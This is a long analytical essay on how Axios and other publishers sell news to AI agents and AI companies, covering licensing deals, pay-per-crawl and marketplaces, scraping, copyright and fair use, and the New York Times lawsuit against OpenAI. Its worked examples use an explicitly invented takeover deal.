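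VandeHei agrees that newsrooms need more than one-off deals, and hopes that Congress or the courts will create "a compensation mechanism". But he told CJR that Axios, a young company that gives most of its stories away, wasn't well placed to fight for one. That explains why Axios took the money, but it doesn't answer Pearce, since a publisher can accept a deal and still campaign for payments to everyone. Neither Axios nor OpenAI would tell CJR whether their contract prevents Axios from suing OpenAI.

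Some of the unease came from inside Axios. Holly Moore, the executive editor of Axios Local, told CJR that employees had asked early on whether it was wise to let OpenAI train on their stories. She said they relaxed once she made clear that nobody had to use AI for reporting. That assurance did not address the training. An unnamed employee said the lack of openness about the deal had added to reporters' unease. Axios has no union, and VandeHei told a panel hosted by OpenAI that his staff "don't have a choice" about embracing AI.

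Axios also covers OpenAI, which funds it, usually without telling readers about the deal. VandeHei told CJR that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence, which he says both sides took for granted. If so, OpenAI would have given up nothing by guaranteeing it in writing, and the guarantee would have protected Axios if the people in charge changed. But Axios has covered local fights over data centers in cities where OpenAI helped fund its reporting, so the money doesn't seem to have kept reporters off the subject.

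A more practical problem is that OpenAI's funding could end before the newsrooms it supports are profitable. VandeHei told Nieman Lab in 2025 that Axios would keep the first four newsrooms after the funding ended, and that a newsroom takes about three years to approach or reach profitability. By August 2026 he was talking about five years. If a newsroom takes that long, Axios has to cover the newsroom's losses for two years after OpenAI's money ends.

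### What is left for Axios Direct to sell?

ChatGPT can already answer questions about free Axios stories, but OpenAI's contract with Axios apparently doesn't cover Axios's most valuable material, the paywalled deal reporting in Pro Deals. This puts the feed for investment firms in a stronger position than the planned feed for individual subscribers, which might carry free news that ChatGPT can already summarize.

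Axios can also sell speed and structure. ChatGPT normally fetches an article when someone asks a question, but a feed could alert a fund to the Pellwick talks (the invented deal from earlier sections) before anyone there knew to ask. It could also put the price and stage of the deal in labelled fields. The public terms of the OpenAI deal don't give ChatGPT users either feature.

The buyers are different too. OpenAI's permission to train on Axios articles presumably doesn't cover a hospital chain that wants to train its own model, so Axios could sell the chain a separate license. This depends on confidential terms, but Axios was in talks with other AI companies in March 2026, so it apparently hadn't promised OpenAI exclusive rights.

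Selling to companies outside the AI industry may also be easier than finding another buyer like OpenAI. Pachal (2026) reports in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that large licensing deals seem to be slowing. One publishing executive told a Digiday event in London that talks with AI companies had almost stopped, and a consultant who tracks AI in newsrooms described the market for deals with model makers as effectively closed.

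### Payment per crawl

Under payment per crawl, an AI company pays for every page its crawler fetches. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, offers this as Pay Per Crawl, which is still in a closed test. The publisher sets a price of at least $0.001 a page and can charge more for some pages than for others. Cloudflare bills the AI company, keeps an undisclosed share, and pays the publisher the rest.

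The startup TollBit had already built a similar gate for bots, and Pachal reports that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed it. Amazon also lets websites on its delivery network charge per request. It settles the payments in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

Publishers can easily check these charges because each one matches a request in their own logs. But the sums are small. Rijo calculates that a million fetches at Cloudflare's minimum price would earn $1,000 before Cloudflare's share. A fund whose agent fetched 1,000 stories a day at that price would pay $365 a year, while even the small fund in the earlier invented example paid $6,000. Cloudflare also hasn't named any crawler that pays.

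A publisher could charge much more for an exclusive story, but the buyer could still fetch it once and reuse the copy, as with the per-query fees in that example. The investment feed's annual fee avoids this problem.

### Really Simple Licensing

With Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard, a publisher can state its terms before a crawler's owner pays. It can specify whether AI systems may train on its articles, summarize them or cite them, and what it wants in return, CJR explains. Axios could, for example, allow free summaries with a link but require a fee for training. The standard's backers appear to include People Inc., Condé Nast, Reddit and Yahoo, according to Digiday.

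RSL can't force AI companies to pay, so it works only if they adopt it too. Publishers have reason to doubt that they will. CJR notes that Wikipedia offered a paid API for years while AI companies copied its pages for free, and got licensing agreements only after it complained in public.

RSL would matter less for Axios Direct, since each customer has to sign a contract before getting any news. It could still be useful inside the feed. If every record stated its permitted uses in a standard form, a customer's software could identify stories licensed only for retrieval and exclude them from training.

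### Payment per use

Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* why Cloudflare is moving away from charging by the crawl. A crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and use it in none. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the visits from well-behaved crawlers go to pages that haven't changed.

In July 2026 Cloudflare began experiments with payment per use, in which a publisher earns money when its work helps produce an answer. In one, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its results and shows them the most common queries that led to those pages. In another, with You.com, an agent can buy a single piece of premium content when it needs one. Cloudflare gives no payment figures.

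Publishers would have to charge more per use than per crawl to earn the same amount. In AirOps research covering more than 548,000 pages, only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its answers. A publisher paid only for those pages would have to charge nearly seven times as much for each. Pachal adds that the other 85 percent still has value, because a page can shape an answer without being cited.

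Google has the best-documented results. It has been paying about 100 publishers based on how much they contribute to its AI answers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) relays figures showing that one publisher made over $1 million in a year and another has made between $50,000 and $60,000 so far. At the invented large-fund fee of $105,000, Axios would need about ten clients to match the first publisher and one to beat the second. Two publishers out of about 100 are too few to show what is typical, and *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) notes that the scheme has skeptics.

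Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is open to many buyers. Publishers set the terms, and companies that build AI products choose what to license as source material for answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace*. Publishers are paid based on "delivered value" and receive reports on how buyers used their work. Vox Media, USA Today Co., the Associated Press and People Inc., which is also building its own APIs, were among the first publishers in the pilot, Digiday reports. No payment figures appear to be public.

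Amazon may also be planning a marketplace. *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story from February, cites a report that Amazon had shown publishing executives slides about one. No launch seems to have followed.

Marketplaces could help publishers that have no sales team for AI companies, and publishers would learn more from usage reports than most do from a private deal. But someone has to decide how much each use is worth. Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* lists factors such as how often answers cite a publisher, how timely the content is and whether it brings visitors back. The AI company holds much of this information. Brookings points out that Google and Microsoft run the schemes that offer to make up for publishers' lost traffic, while their own AI products help cause the loss.

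Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, cites Brian Morrissey's explanation that prices are low because most content isn't unique. An AI system needs only one enchilada recipe, so it can ignore every publisher that charges for one. A scoop about a takeover is harder to replace, at least for the first few minutes, which gives Axios some power to set its price. Axios would have much less power over price if it sold its general news in a marketplace.

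Selling directly also has disadvantages for Axios. It has to find and persuade each customer, while a marketplace could bring in buyers it has never heard of. Under a flat fee, it also earns nothing extra when a fund's agent uses its reporting much more than expected. Nothing known about Axios Direct would prevent Axios from also offering its free articles in a marketplace.

### Dow Jones sells what is behind the articles

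Dow Jones, owned by News Corp, is the closest comparison for the investment feed. It has sold machine-readable news to traders since 2007, but its current plan depends more on data and software. Ulrike Langer, who writes a newsletter on AI in the media, says Dow Jones's chief executive, Almar Latour, combines news, data, analysis and events around subjects such as energy or geopolitical risk. Each product is meant to lead customers to the next, until they depend on Dow Jones for part of their work.

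Dow Jones is therefore fairly relaxed about AI systems that summarize its journalism. Scott Havens, its chief growth officer, said people might one day read the Wall Street Journal "through OpenAI, Anthropic or whatever". An agent can summarize today's article about investment advisers, but the summary won't include the company's twenty-year database of how the best wealth managers invest. A bank that has built its procedures around such a database would also find it inconvenient to switch.

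Latour is aiming for $1 billion in annual EBITDA, a measure of operating profit, across the whole company. That goal doesn't show how much AI agents bring in, but it does show how much larger this kind of business can be than Axios Pro, which earned $2 million in 2022.

Axios has less of this kind to sell. The closest is the Deals Tracker, which has 60,000 deals. If Axios included it in the feed, a fund could use the data in its own models and would have more reason to renew than if the feed carried only news, even in a month without important scoops.

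### The Economist keeps agents outside the paywall

The Economist has been more cautious. Josh Muncke, its vice president for generative AI, expects the web to split into one version for people and another for machines. According to Langer, the company has begun writing pages for agents in a plain question-and-answer format, but only marketing material and sales pages aimed at businesses. Business customers increasingly ask ChatGPT or Claude what to buy, so these pages could bring in subscriptions even if no AI company pays to read them.

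The Economist's ChatGPT app, launched in May 2026, has the same limits. It only shows charts from the publication's tracker of Donald Trump's approval ratings, which anyone can already see for free. Muncke said this let the company experiment without exposing its premium journalism.

Axios is putting its premium journalism into a feed for agents, while the Economist doesn't supply its paid articles to agents. Axios sends the feed only to firms that have paid, so its paid reporting stays closed to the public, as the Economist's does. But once a fund's agent has the Pellwick story, Axios has to trust the fund not to pass it on, a risk the Economist avoids.

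### Time sells advertisements to bots

Time instead charges advertisers, who since 28 July 2026 have paid to put their messages on pages that only AI agents see. The magazine removed the paywall from its 100-year archive in 2023. In June 2026 it began to block AI bots by default, but it gives about 70 of them access to Markdown versions of its pages. Langer reports that a bot can process one of these pages in about a quarter of a second instead of a minute.

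Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports that the advertiser supplies a brief, which the technology company Mobian turns into questions and answers and inserts in the Markdown pages under the label "sponsored content". Mobian then tracks how often and how favorably AI search engines repeat the message. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were the first to buy these ads.

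Perplexity, an AI search company that also licenses Time's journalism, called the advertisements deceptive and blocked them from its search index. It warned that publishers who use them could lose some of their trust score. A lower score could also hurt Time's business of advising companies on how to appear in AI answers, because Time uses its own frequent citations as proof of its expertise.

In The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said he had shown Perplexity the Markdown page and the ordinary page side by side. He called the format the "most transparent and cleanest way" to present information to a crawler. Howard is right that the bot can see the label, but Perplexity has the stronger case on whether the person who asked the question will see it, because the label may not reach them.

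It also isn't clear what advertisers get. Howard said Time records more AI visits to some articles than citations of them, and concluded that AI systems store what they crawl and use it later. If so, an advertisement shown to a bot once could influence many answers. But the gap could also arise because Time's tools miss some citations, which is likely if they track only a sample of answers. Mobian's chief executive described the response as "extremely positive" but gave no figures.

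Time has licensing deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon, but they don't seem to have solved its money problem. Its chief executive, Jessica Sibley, said in 2025 that they were "not financially game-changing". Axios could run advertisements like Time's on its free pages, but putting them in Axios Direct would undermine the feed.

### Every charges the reader once

The $288 subscription to Every, a publication about AI, covers agents, so Every doesn't ask AI companies or advertisers to pay for them. Abu-Fadel reports that some articles come with databases, that writers include prompts subscribers can copy into an AI tool, and that some guides have buttons that open them in Claude or ChatGPT.

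This costs Every little to run, because it doesn't have to count requests or negotiate with anyone. Every also keeps the subscriber, who still pays even if an agent does the reading. The risk is that one person's agent could supply a whole office. A publisher would lose little on a $288 subscription, but it could lose dozens of seats at an investment firm, as in the earlier example. Abu-Fadel found no revenue figures for Every's agent features, so it's unknown whether they attract subscribers or only please existing ones.

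### Who pays, and who keeps the customer?

Langer argues that each publisher's approach to agents follows from what it already sells. Axios makes money from its free news by reaching many people, so it lets ChatGPT use that news and link back. Professionals pay for its deal news because others don't have it, so Axios sells that to them directly.

Axios also deals directly with customers of the investment feed, so it knows who they are, sets the price and can offer them a renewal or another product. When someone reads Axios reporting in ChatGPT, OpenAI has that customer relationship. The table compares the main examples by customer relationship and payment.

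| Example | Who pays | For what use | On what measure | Who keeps the customer | What is known of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Direct, investment feed | Investment firms | Deal news for their agents | Company size and assets | Axios | No public price or sales |
| Axios's contract with OpenAI | OpenAI | ChatGPT answers and training | Three-year contract | OpenAI | Confidential; covers start-up costs of local newsletters |
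| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | AI companies | Copying pages | Each page fetched | The AI company | At least $0.001 a page; no payers named |
| Google's pilot | Google | AI answers | Contribution to answers | Google | Over $1 million in a year for one publisher, $50,000 to $60,000 for another |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Companies that build AI products | Source text for answers | "Delivered value" | The company that runs the AI product | No payments made public |
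| Dow Jones | Businesses | Data, analysis and tools | Product bought | Dow Jones | Company-wide goal of $1 billion in EBITDA |
| The Economist | Subscribers | Journalism behind the paywall; agents get free pages | Subscription | The Economist | Any gain from agents would come through new subscriptions |
| Time's advertisements for agents | Advertisers | Messages on pages for bots | Campaign, with no guaranteed place in answers | The AI company | Two early buyers named; no results in figures |
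| Every | Readers | Reading by subscribers and their agents | Flat subscription | Every | $288 a year; no separate figure for agents |

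## Why would a company pay for news that it can scrape or get from a chatbot?

An investment firm that finds Axios Direct too expensive can instead have its agent get news from free reports, a chatbot, or another company's existing copy of the web. US law gives Axios few ways to stop the firm from using the facts its agent finds in these sources.

### Companies that resell the web

Scraping is the automatic copying of web pages, with or without the publisher's permission. Data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape on a large scale and sell the results, so a customer's software can search recent articles without its own crawler. Pachal writes that their customers include advertising agencies, investment firms and even other publishers.

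The media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein counted 21 vendors of this kind and more than 70 companies that pay them, including BCG, IBM, PwC and the law firm Latham & Watkins, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Companies like these might also buy the feed that Axios plans to offer for internal models in 2027. They already pay for web content, but publishers get none of the money. In Digiday's *From ad tech tax to AI data brokers*, one publishing executive compared the brokers to advertising middlemen who are "taking a 100% fee".

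Goldstein puts the market at $1 billion, using data from the research firm Mordor Intelligence, but that probably overstates the trade in news. Zyte's *2026 Web Scraping Industry Report* (2026) cites a Mordor figure of $1.03 billion for 2025 that covers all web scraping, including by online shops that track their rivals' prices. If Goldstein used the same estimate, news accounts for only part of it. Nobody seems to have published a figure for news alone.

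### Can publishers keep the bots out?

Most of the numbers on bots come from companies that sell products for dealing with them. TollBit helps publishers charge bots, while DataDome and Human Security sell software that blocks them. All three benefit when publishers worry about bots, but they also see a lot of traffic that nobody else can measure.

Companies that measure web traffic agree that AI traffic is growing but not on how much there is. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, or about 3 percent of visits, up from one in 200 at the start of that year, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. 51Degrees, which sells software that identifies visitors' devices, puts AI bots at 13 percent of all web traffic (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). The two companies measured different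 sites at different times. Human Security found that scraper traffic grew 597 percent in a year, Fortune (2026) reports, but that doesn't mean scrapers make up most of the traffic.

Publishers usually try to keep bots out with robots.txt, a file that lists which bots may visit which pages, but nothing forces a bot to obey it. Some AI bots, called page fetchers, open a page because someone has just asked a chatbot a question. In the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of the page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites opened pages that robots.txt barred them from visiting, according to PPC Land (2026). TollBit had earlier reported that about 30 percent of scrapes by AI bots in general violated robots.txt.

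Some of these violations occur because AI companies disagree about when robots.txt applies. OpenAI and Perplexity state in their documentation that it may not apply when a user has asked for the page, while Anthropic promises that its bots will respect it. TollBit counts every bot visit to a page that robots.txt disallows as a violation, whatever the company's policy.

A publisher can also block the bot at its server, but most sites do this badly. DataDome sent ten test bots to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3 percent of the sites let all ten in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. Even People Inc., which has worked hard on blocking, can't stop every scraper. Jon Roberts, its chief innovation officer, says some bots pose as Google's crawler or route requests through home devices to look like ordinary readers. Pachal (2026), in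 *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*, concludes that no publisher should base its strategy on stopping scrapers. Roberts later told Pachal that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do identify their crawlers, so the disguised bots mostly belong to others.

Blocking can also hurt the publisher. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, said at an Axios event in June 2026 that "we can't actually block Google", because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI.

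Axios has all of these problems with its free news. The investment feed is better protected, because even a bot that ignores robots.txt has to log in to get a Pro Deals story. Its stories are more likely to leak through customers. Digiday reports that when publishers lock down their own sites, their stories often reappear on large portals and customers' sites that carry their feeds, where scrapers copy them.

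### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher copied names and numbers from a telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher because the listings were facts and the work of collecting them earned no protection.

Under that rule, anyone may report that Harrow Foods is in talks to buy Pellwick (the invented deal from earlier sections), even if an Axios reporter spent a month finding out. The wording of the 240-word story is protected, but an LLM can restate its facts in new sentences within seconds, so that protection is worth much less to a publisher than it used to be. A structured record has even less protection because it contains little except facts, so Axios has to rely more on its contracts as it cuts its articles down to labelled fields.

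US law also allows some copying of the wording itself under an exception called fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They can rule one way on training a model and another way on a chatbot's answers.

AI companies have done well so far in court cases about training. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* cites both. But the judge in *Kadrey* wrote that AI companies will generally need to pay for the works they train on, because their models could flood the market with competing works. That remark didn't decide the case, and no higher court has settled whether training is fair use.

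Answers are legally riskier for AI companies than training, especially when a chatbot has just fetched the article. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the New York Times case. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports the foundation's view that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. An answer that gives only a deal's price and buyer, in new words, would be much safer than one that follows the article sentence by sentence.

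### The New York Times case

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in New York is hearing the case together with claims by other publishers and authors. On 4 September 2026, both companies and five news organizations asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions without a trial. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures can be right because the first measures the system's output and the second measures its input.

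A brief unsealed on 17 September quotes embarrassing remarks by people at Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Pachal, Brent Hecht, a director at Microsoft, wrote in early 2023 of "the largest theft of labor in human history". When a researcher described getting around the Times's paywall, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period".

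Turley's remark may matter most, since it bears on the market for the original articles. But a court could decide that only some kinds of substitution count. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that the harm must come from copies of the protected wording. If so, the loss of a reader who stops visiting the Times because ChatGPT supplies the facts wouldn't count as harm.

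The Justice Department supports OpenAI on training. It argues that licensing fees would hamper innovation and favor the largest technology companies, which can afford them. But it accepts that an answer that reconstructs an original work may not be fair use. Its brief is only advisory, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The Times argues that Judge Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for New York instead of the recent lower-court rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Stein had not ruled by early November and seems not to have ruled since.

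In September, more than 300 publishing executives also planned to press Congress for a bill against unauthorized scraping, according to *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* (Guaglione, 2026).

The case matters less to the investment feed than to most other ways of selling news to AI companies. A fund will still be free to use facts it finds in a rival's report even if the Times wins completely, and Pro Deals will still be behind a login if OpenAI does. The Justice Department says in a footnote to its brief that, whatever the court decides about training, publishers can still license "specialized access to real-time, pay-walled, proprietary, and other content".

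The feed for companies' own models would lose more of its value if training on public articles is fair use. A hospital chain could then train on Axios's free coverage without a license, and would need to pay Axios only for paywalled text, fresh text or convenience.

### "Hot news"

One legal doctrine protects facts for a short time. During the First World War, the International News Service copied the Associated Press's reports from bulletin boards and early editions of newspapers on the East Coast and telegraphed them to its own customers. In 1918, the Supreme Court ruled for AP, even though AP had no copyright in the facts.

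The doctrine now survives only in the law of some states, mainly New York, and courts there have kept it narrow. In a 1997 case about basketball scores sent to pagers, a federal appeals court set out what a publisher must show:

- It spent money to gather the information.
- The information loses value quickly.
- The other company is using that work without paying for its own.
- The two compete directly.
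- Such copying would leave so little reason to gather the information that the product might disappear or get much worse.

The same court narrowed the doctrine further in 2011. Theflyonthewall.com had been publishing investment banks' stock recommendations before the banks' salespeople could call their clients. A lower court ordered the website to delay publication, by up to two hours for recommendations issued during the trading day. The appeals court overturned that order, ruling that federal copyright law preempted the banks' claim.

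Axios would struggle to use the doctrine against a fund, because a fund doesn't sell news. Axios would have a better case against a broker that copied every Pro Deals story and sold it to traders a minute later. A rival newsroom that credits Axios and does its own reporting would face little risk.

### What a contract adds

A contract can restrict how a customer uses facts that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc under a license that barred commercial use, and a customer sold access to them online. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the license, even though the listings were the same sort of facts as those in *Feist*.

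The federal appeals court in New York has been less willing to enforce website terms. The lyrics site Genius forbade commercial copying, and used a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes to detect its transcriptions in Google's search results. Genius still lost in 2022 because the court held that its claim was really about copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Axios should have a stronger claim than Genius did against customers who have signed a contract and promised to pay. It could forbid them to resell the records, train on them or keep them after the contract ends.

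But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose the fund's agent mentions the Pellwick talks in a letter to 300 investors, and one of them posts the news online. Axios could claim against the fund if its contract forbade sharing, but it would have no contract with the investor and no copyright in the fact. It would also have trouble proving where the fact came from. A sentence copied from the full story might point to the fund, but once other newsrooms have the story, "Harrow, Pellwick, $2.4 billion" could have come from anyone.

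A fund would have little use for news it couldn't share at all, so a workable contract might let the agent share conclusions with the fund's staff and clients but forbid it to pass on whole records or run an alert service for outsiders. Axios could cancel the key of a customer that broke these rules, which would be quicker than suing.

### One scoop over a day

A fund that pays for Axios Direct gets paywalled stories, a head start, clear permission to use the text, and a publisher that is supposed to be reliable. The value of these benefits changes with time. Suppose Axios sends the Pellwick record at 9:02 a.m. and a rival publishes a free report, credited to Axios, at 9:10. At 9:40, Axios corrects the price from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion. The next morning, Harrow confirms the talks in a press release.

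| Reason to pay | After one minute | After one hour | After one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall | Only Axios's customers have the story | The main facts are free, but the full story may have details that rivals lack | Only the background and the archive are still worth paying for |
| Head start | A trader can act before most of the market | It's over for a trader, but a private equity firm may have reached Pellwick's owners first | The private equity firm may still be ahead of its rivals |
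| Clear permission | It makes little difference to a quick decision | It still makes little difference, because the facts are free to use | The fund can store the text and give it to its model without legal doubt |
| Reliability | It matters most, because there is no second source | The feed has the new price, while the rival's report may have the old one | Harrow's own statement is better evidence |

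A chatbot or a broker can't supply the story at 9:03, because no free report exists yet. Soon after 9:10, either might have it. The trader is paying mainly to get the story about eight minutes earlier.

An eight-minute head start could easily be worth the price. If a large fund pays $105,000 a year, as in the invented pricing example, and gets 20 usable scoops, each costs $5,250. A fund that buys 100,000 Pellwick shares would cover that by paying about 5 cents less per share than at 9:10. But the feed's other customers get the same record, so a fund that trades more slowly than they do might save nothing.

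Clear permission to use the text is the most lasting reason to pay. A large firm with a legal department will want to know where its data came from, and a data broker may not be able to tell it. Courts have been fairly tolerant of scraping public pages, but taking text from behind a login is legally riskier. Permission is worth very little to a small fund that only wants news of acquisitions.

TollBit (2026) argues that AI developers spend heavily on scraping equipment and still get unreliable access. TollBit has an interest in this argument because it wants developers to pay publishers through TollBit instead. The argument is still reasonable for an AI company that needs millions of pages, but it is weaker for a fund that needs a few dozen deal stories a day and can leave the scraping to a broker.

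### Is most news replaceable?

Brian Morrissey's point that an AI system needs only one enchilada recipe applies to a lot of news too. Hundreds of sites report the same unemployment figure, so none of them can charge much for it.

Pachal replies that the brokers' income shows that companies will pay for current content. It does, but that doesn't refute Morrissey, because a broker's customer is paying to search thousands of sites at once and may not care if any one of them disappears. The broker can charge for the collection even if each article is worth almost nothing.

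Brookings makes a different objection, that AI systems need a constant supply of good human work and will get worse if publishers can't afford to produce it. This gives AI companies a good reason to keep journalism as a whole alive. But each company would do better if the others paid for it, so the argument gives a single publisher little bargaining power.

Vogel thinks scarcity gives publishers leverage, because AI needs "a model, power and inputs", and publishers supply the inputs. People Inc. has deals with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, even though its site Allrecipes publishes the kind of content Morrissey has in mind. Those deals are evidence against the strictest version of his argument. But AI companies may have signed them partly to avoid lawsuits, which is how some publishers see licensing, according to Digiday.

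Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor in Copenhagen, called the resulting market "extremely uneven". In a prediction for 2025, he expected most publishers to find no technology company interested in paying them. Ulrike Langer told The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* that agencies such as Reuters and AP can earn "serious money for structured news feeds", but she put everyone below the agencies and largest publishers in a second tier. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, sees the same divide in training licenses. Stanford Law School's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) quotes him as saying these are "largely limited" to famous news sources and companies that can supply a great deal of content at once.

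Axios is too small to compete with Reuters on volume, so its deal scoops, not its general news, are its best chance of reaching the top tier.

VandeHei expects demand for news checked by people to "surge" as AI spreads. Like Morrissey, he expects undistinctive general news to wither, but he thinks people and businesses that actively look for good information will want more than machines can give everyone. He offers no figures for this, says some of his plans rest on assumptions, and has a product to sell.

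VandeHei could be right, because as agents deal with other agents, someone has to check what they are told. Pachal (2026), in *Media brands still have a role in a world of AI agents*, suggests that publishers already do this kind of work. He quotes Khalifa Al Qama of the Dubai Future Foundation, which paid for Pachal's trip, as saying "You need a third-party verifier". But Al Qama was talking about agents in general, and companies that need a verifier may not pay a news publisher to be one. A fund could spend the money on its own analysts. The best evidence for VandeHei's view would be customers who renew after a year in which they could have used a chatbot instead.

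### What do other readers lose?

If Axios sends its best reporting to paying firms' machines first, other people may lose money, information or attention. Someone who sells Pellwick shares for $20 at 9:03 could be selling to a fund whose agent has just read that they may be worth $22. Few people trade at exactly the wrong minute, and Pro Deals subscribers already have this kind of advantage, but the feed provides it faster.

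Selling early access has caused trouble before. Thomson Reuters used to sell a university's widely followed survey of American consumers to some high-speed traders two seconds before its other subscribers got it. It suspended the practice in 2013, during an investigation by New York's attorney general. Axios should therefore say clearly whether feed customers get stories before Pro Deals subscribers do. A publisher's own scoop is different from a university survey, though, and publishers may generally sell their reporting to whomever they like.

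The loss could be greater if no other outlet reports the story. If Pellwick were a private company in a small town, its workers and suppliers would have good reason to want to know about a sale, but national newsrooms might ignore it. The fund's agent would have the news in seconds, while the town might wait months for an announcement. The weakness of copyright helps the public here, because a local reporter who hears about the talks is free to report them, no matter who found out first.

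The feed could also affect what Axios covers. When clients pay $105,000 a year for takeover news, an editor has a reason to hire another takeover reporter before one who covers school boards.

Axios's free coverage, especially its local newsletters, is a partial answer, because free news about a city council doesn't replace a paywalled story about the city's largest employer. VandeHei also plans an AI "Super System" to track government action, community data and events, which he hopes will let Axios hire journalists in hundreds or even thousands of communities. If profits from the feed helped pay for that, people who never use an agent would benefit too.

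VandeHei expects "passive news consumers" to be fully satisfied with what AI chooses for them, so many people who could read Axios's checked reporting for free may never open it. They would depend on chatbots to find it, which is a good reason for Axios to keep its free stories open to chatbots.

Axios could do more for other readers at little cost by making deal stories free after a day. By then, the trader no longer has a head start and rivals have reported most of the facts. Subscribers would still have the early access, the records and the right to use them, and Pellwick's workers could read the story. Axios has not announced such a plan.
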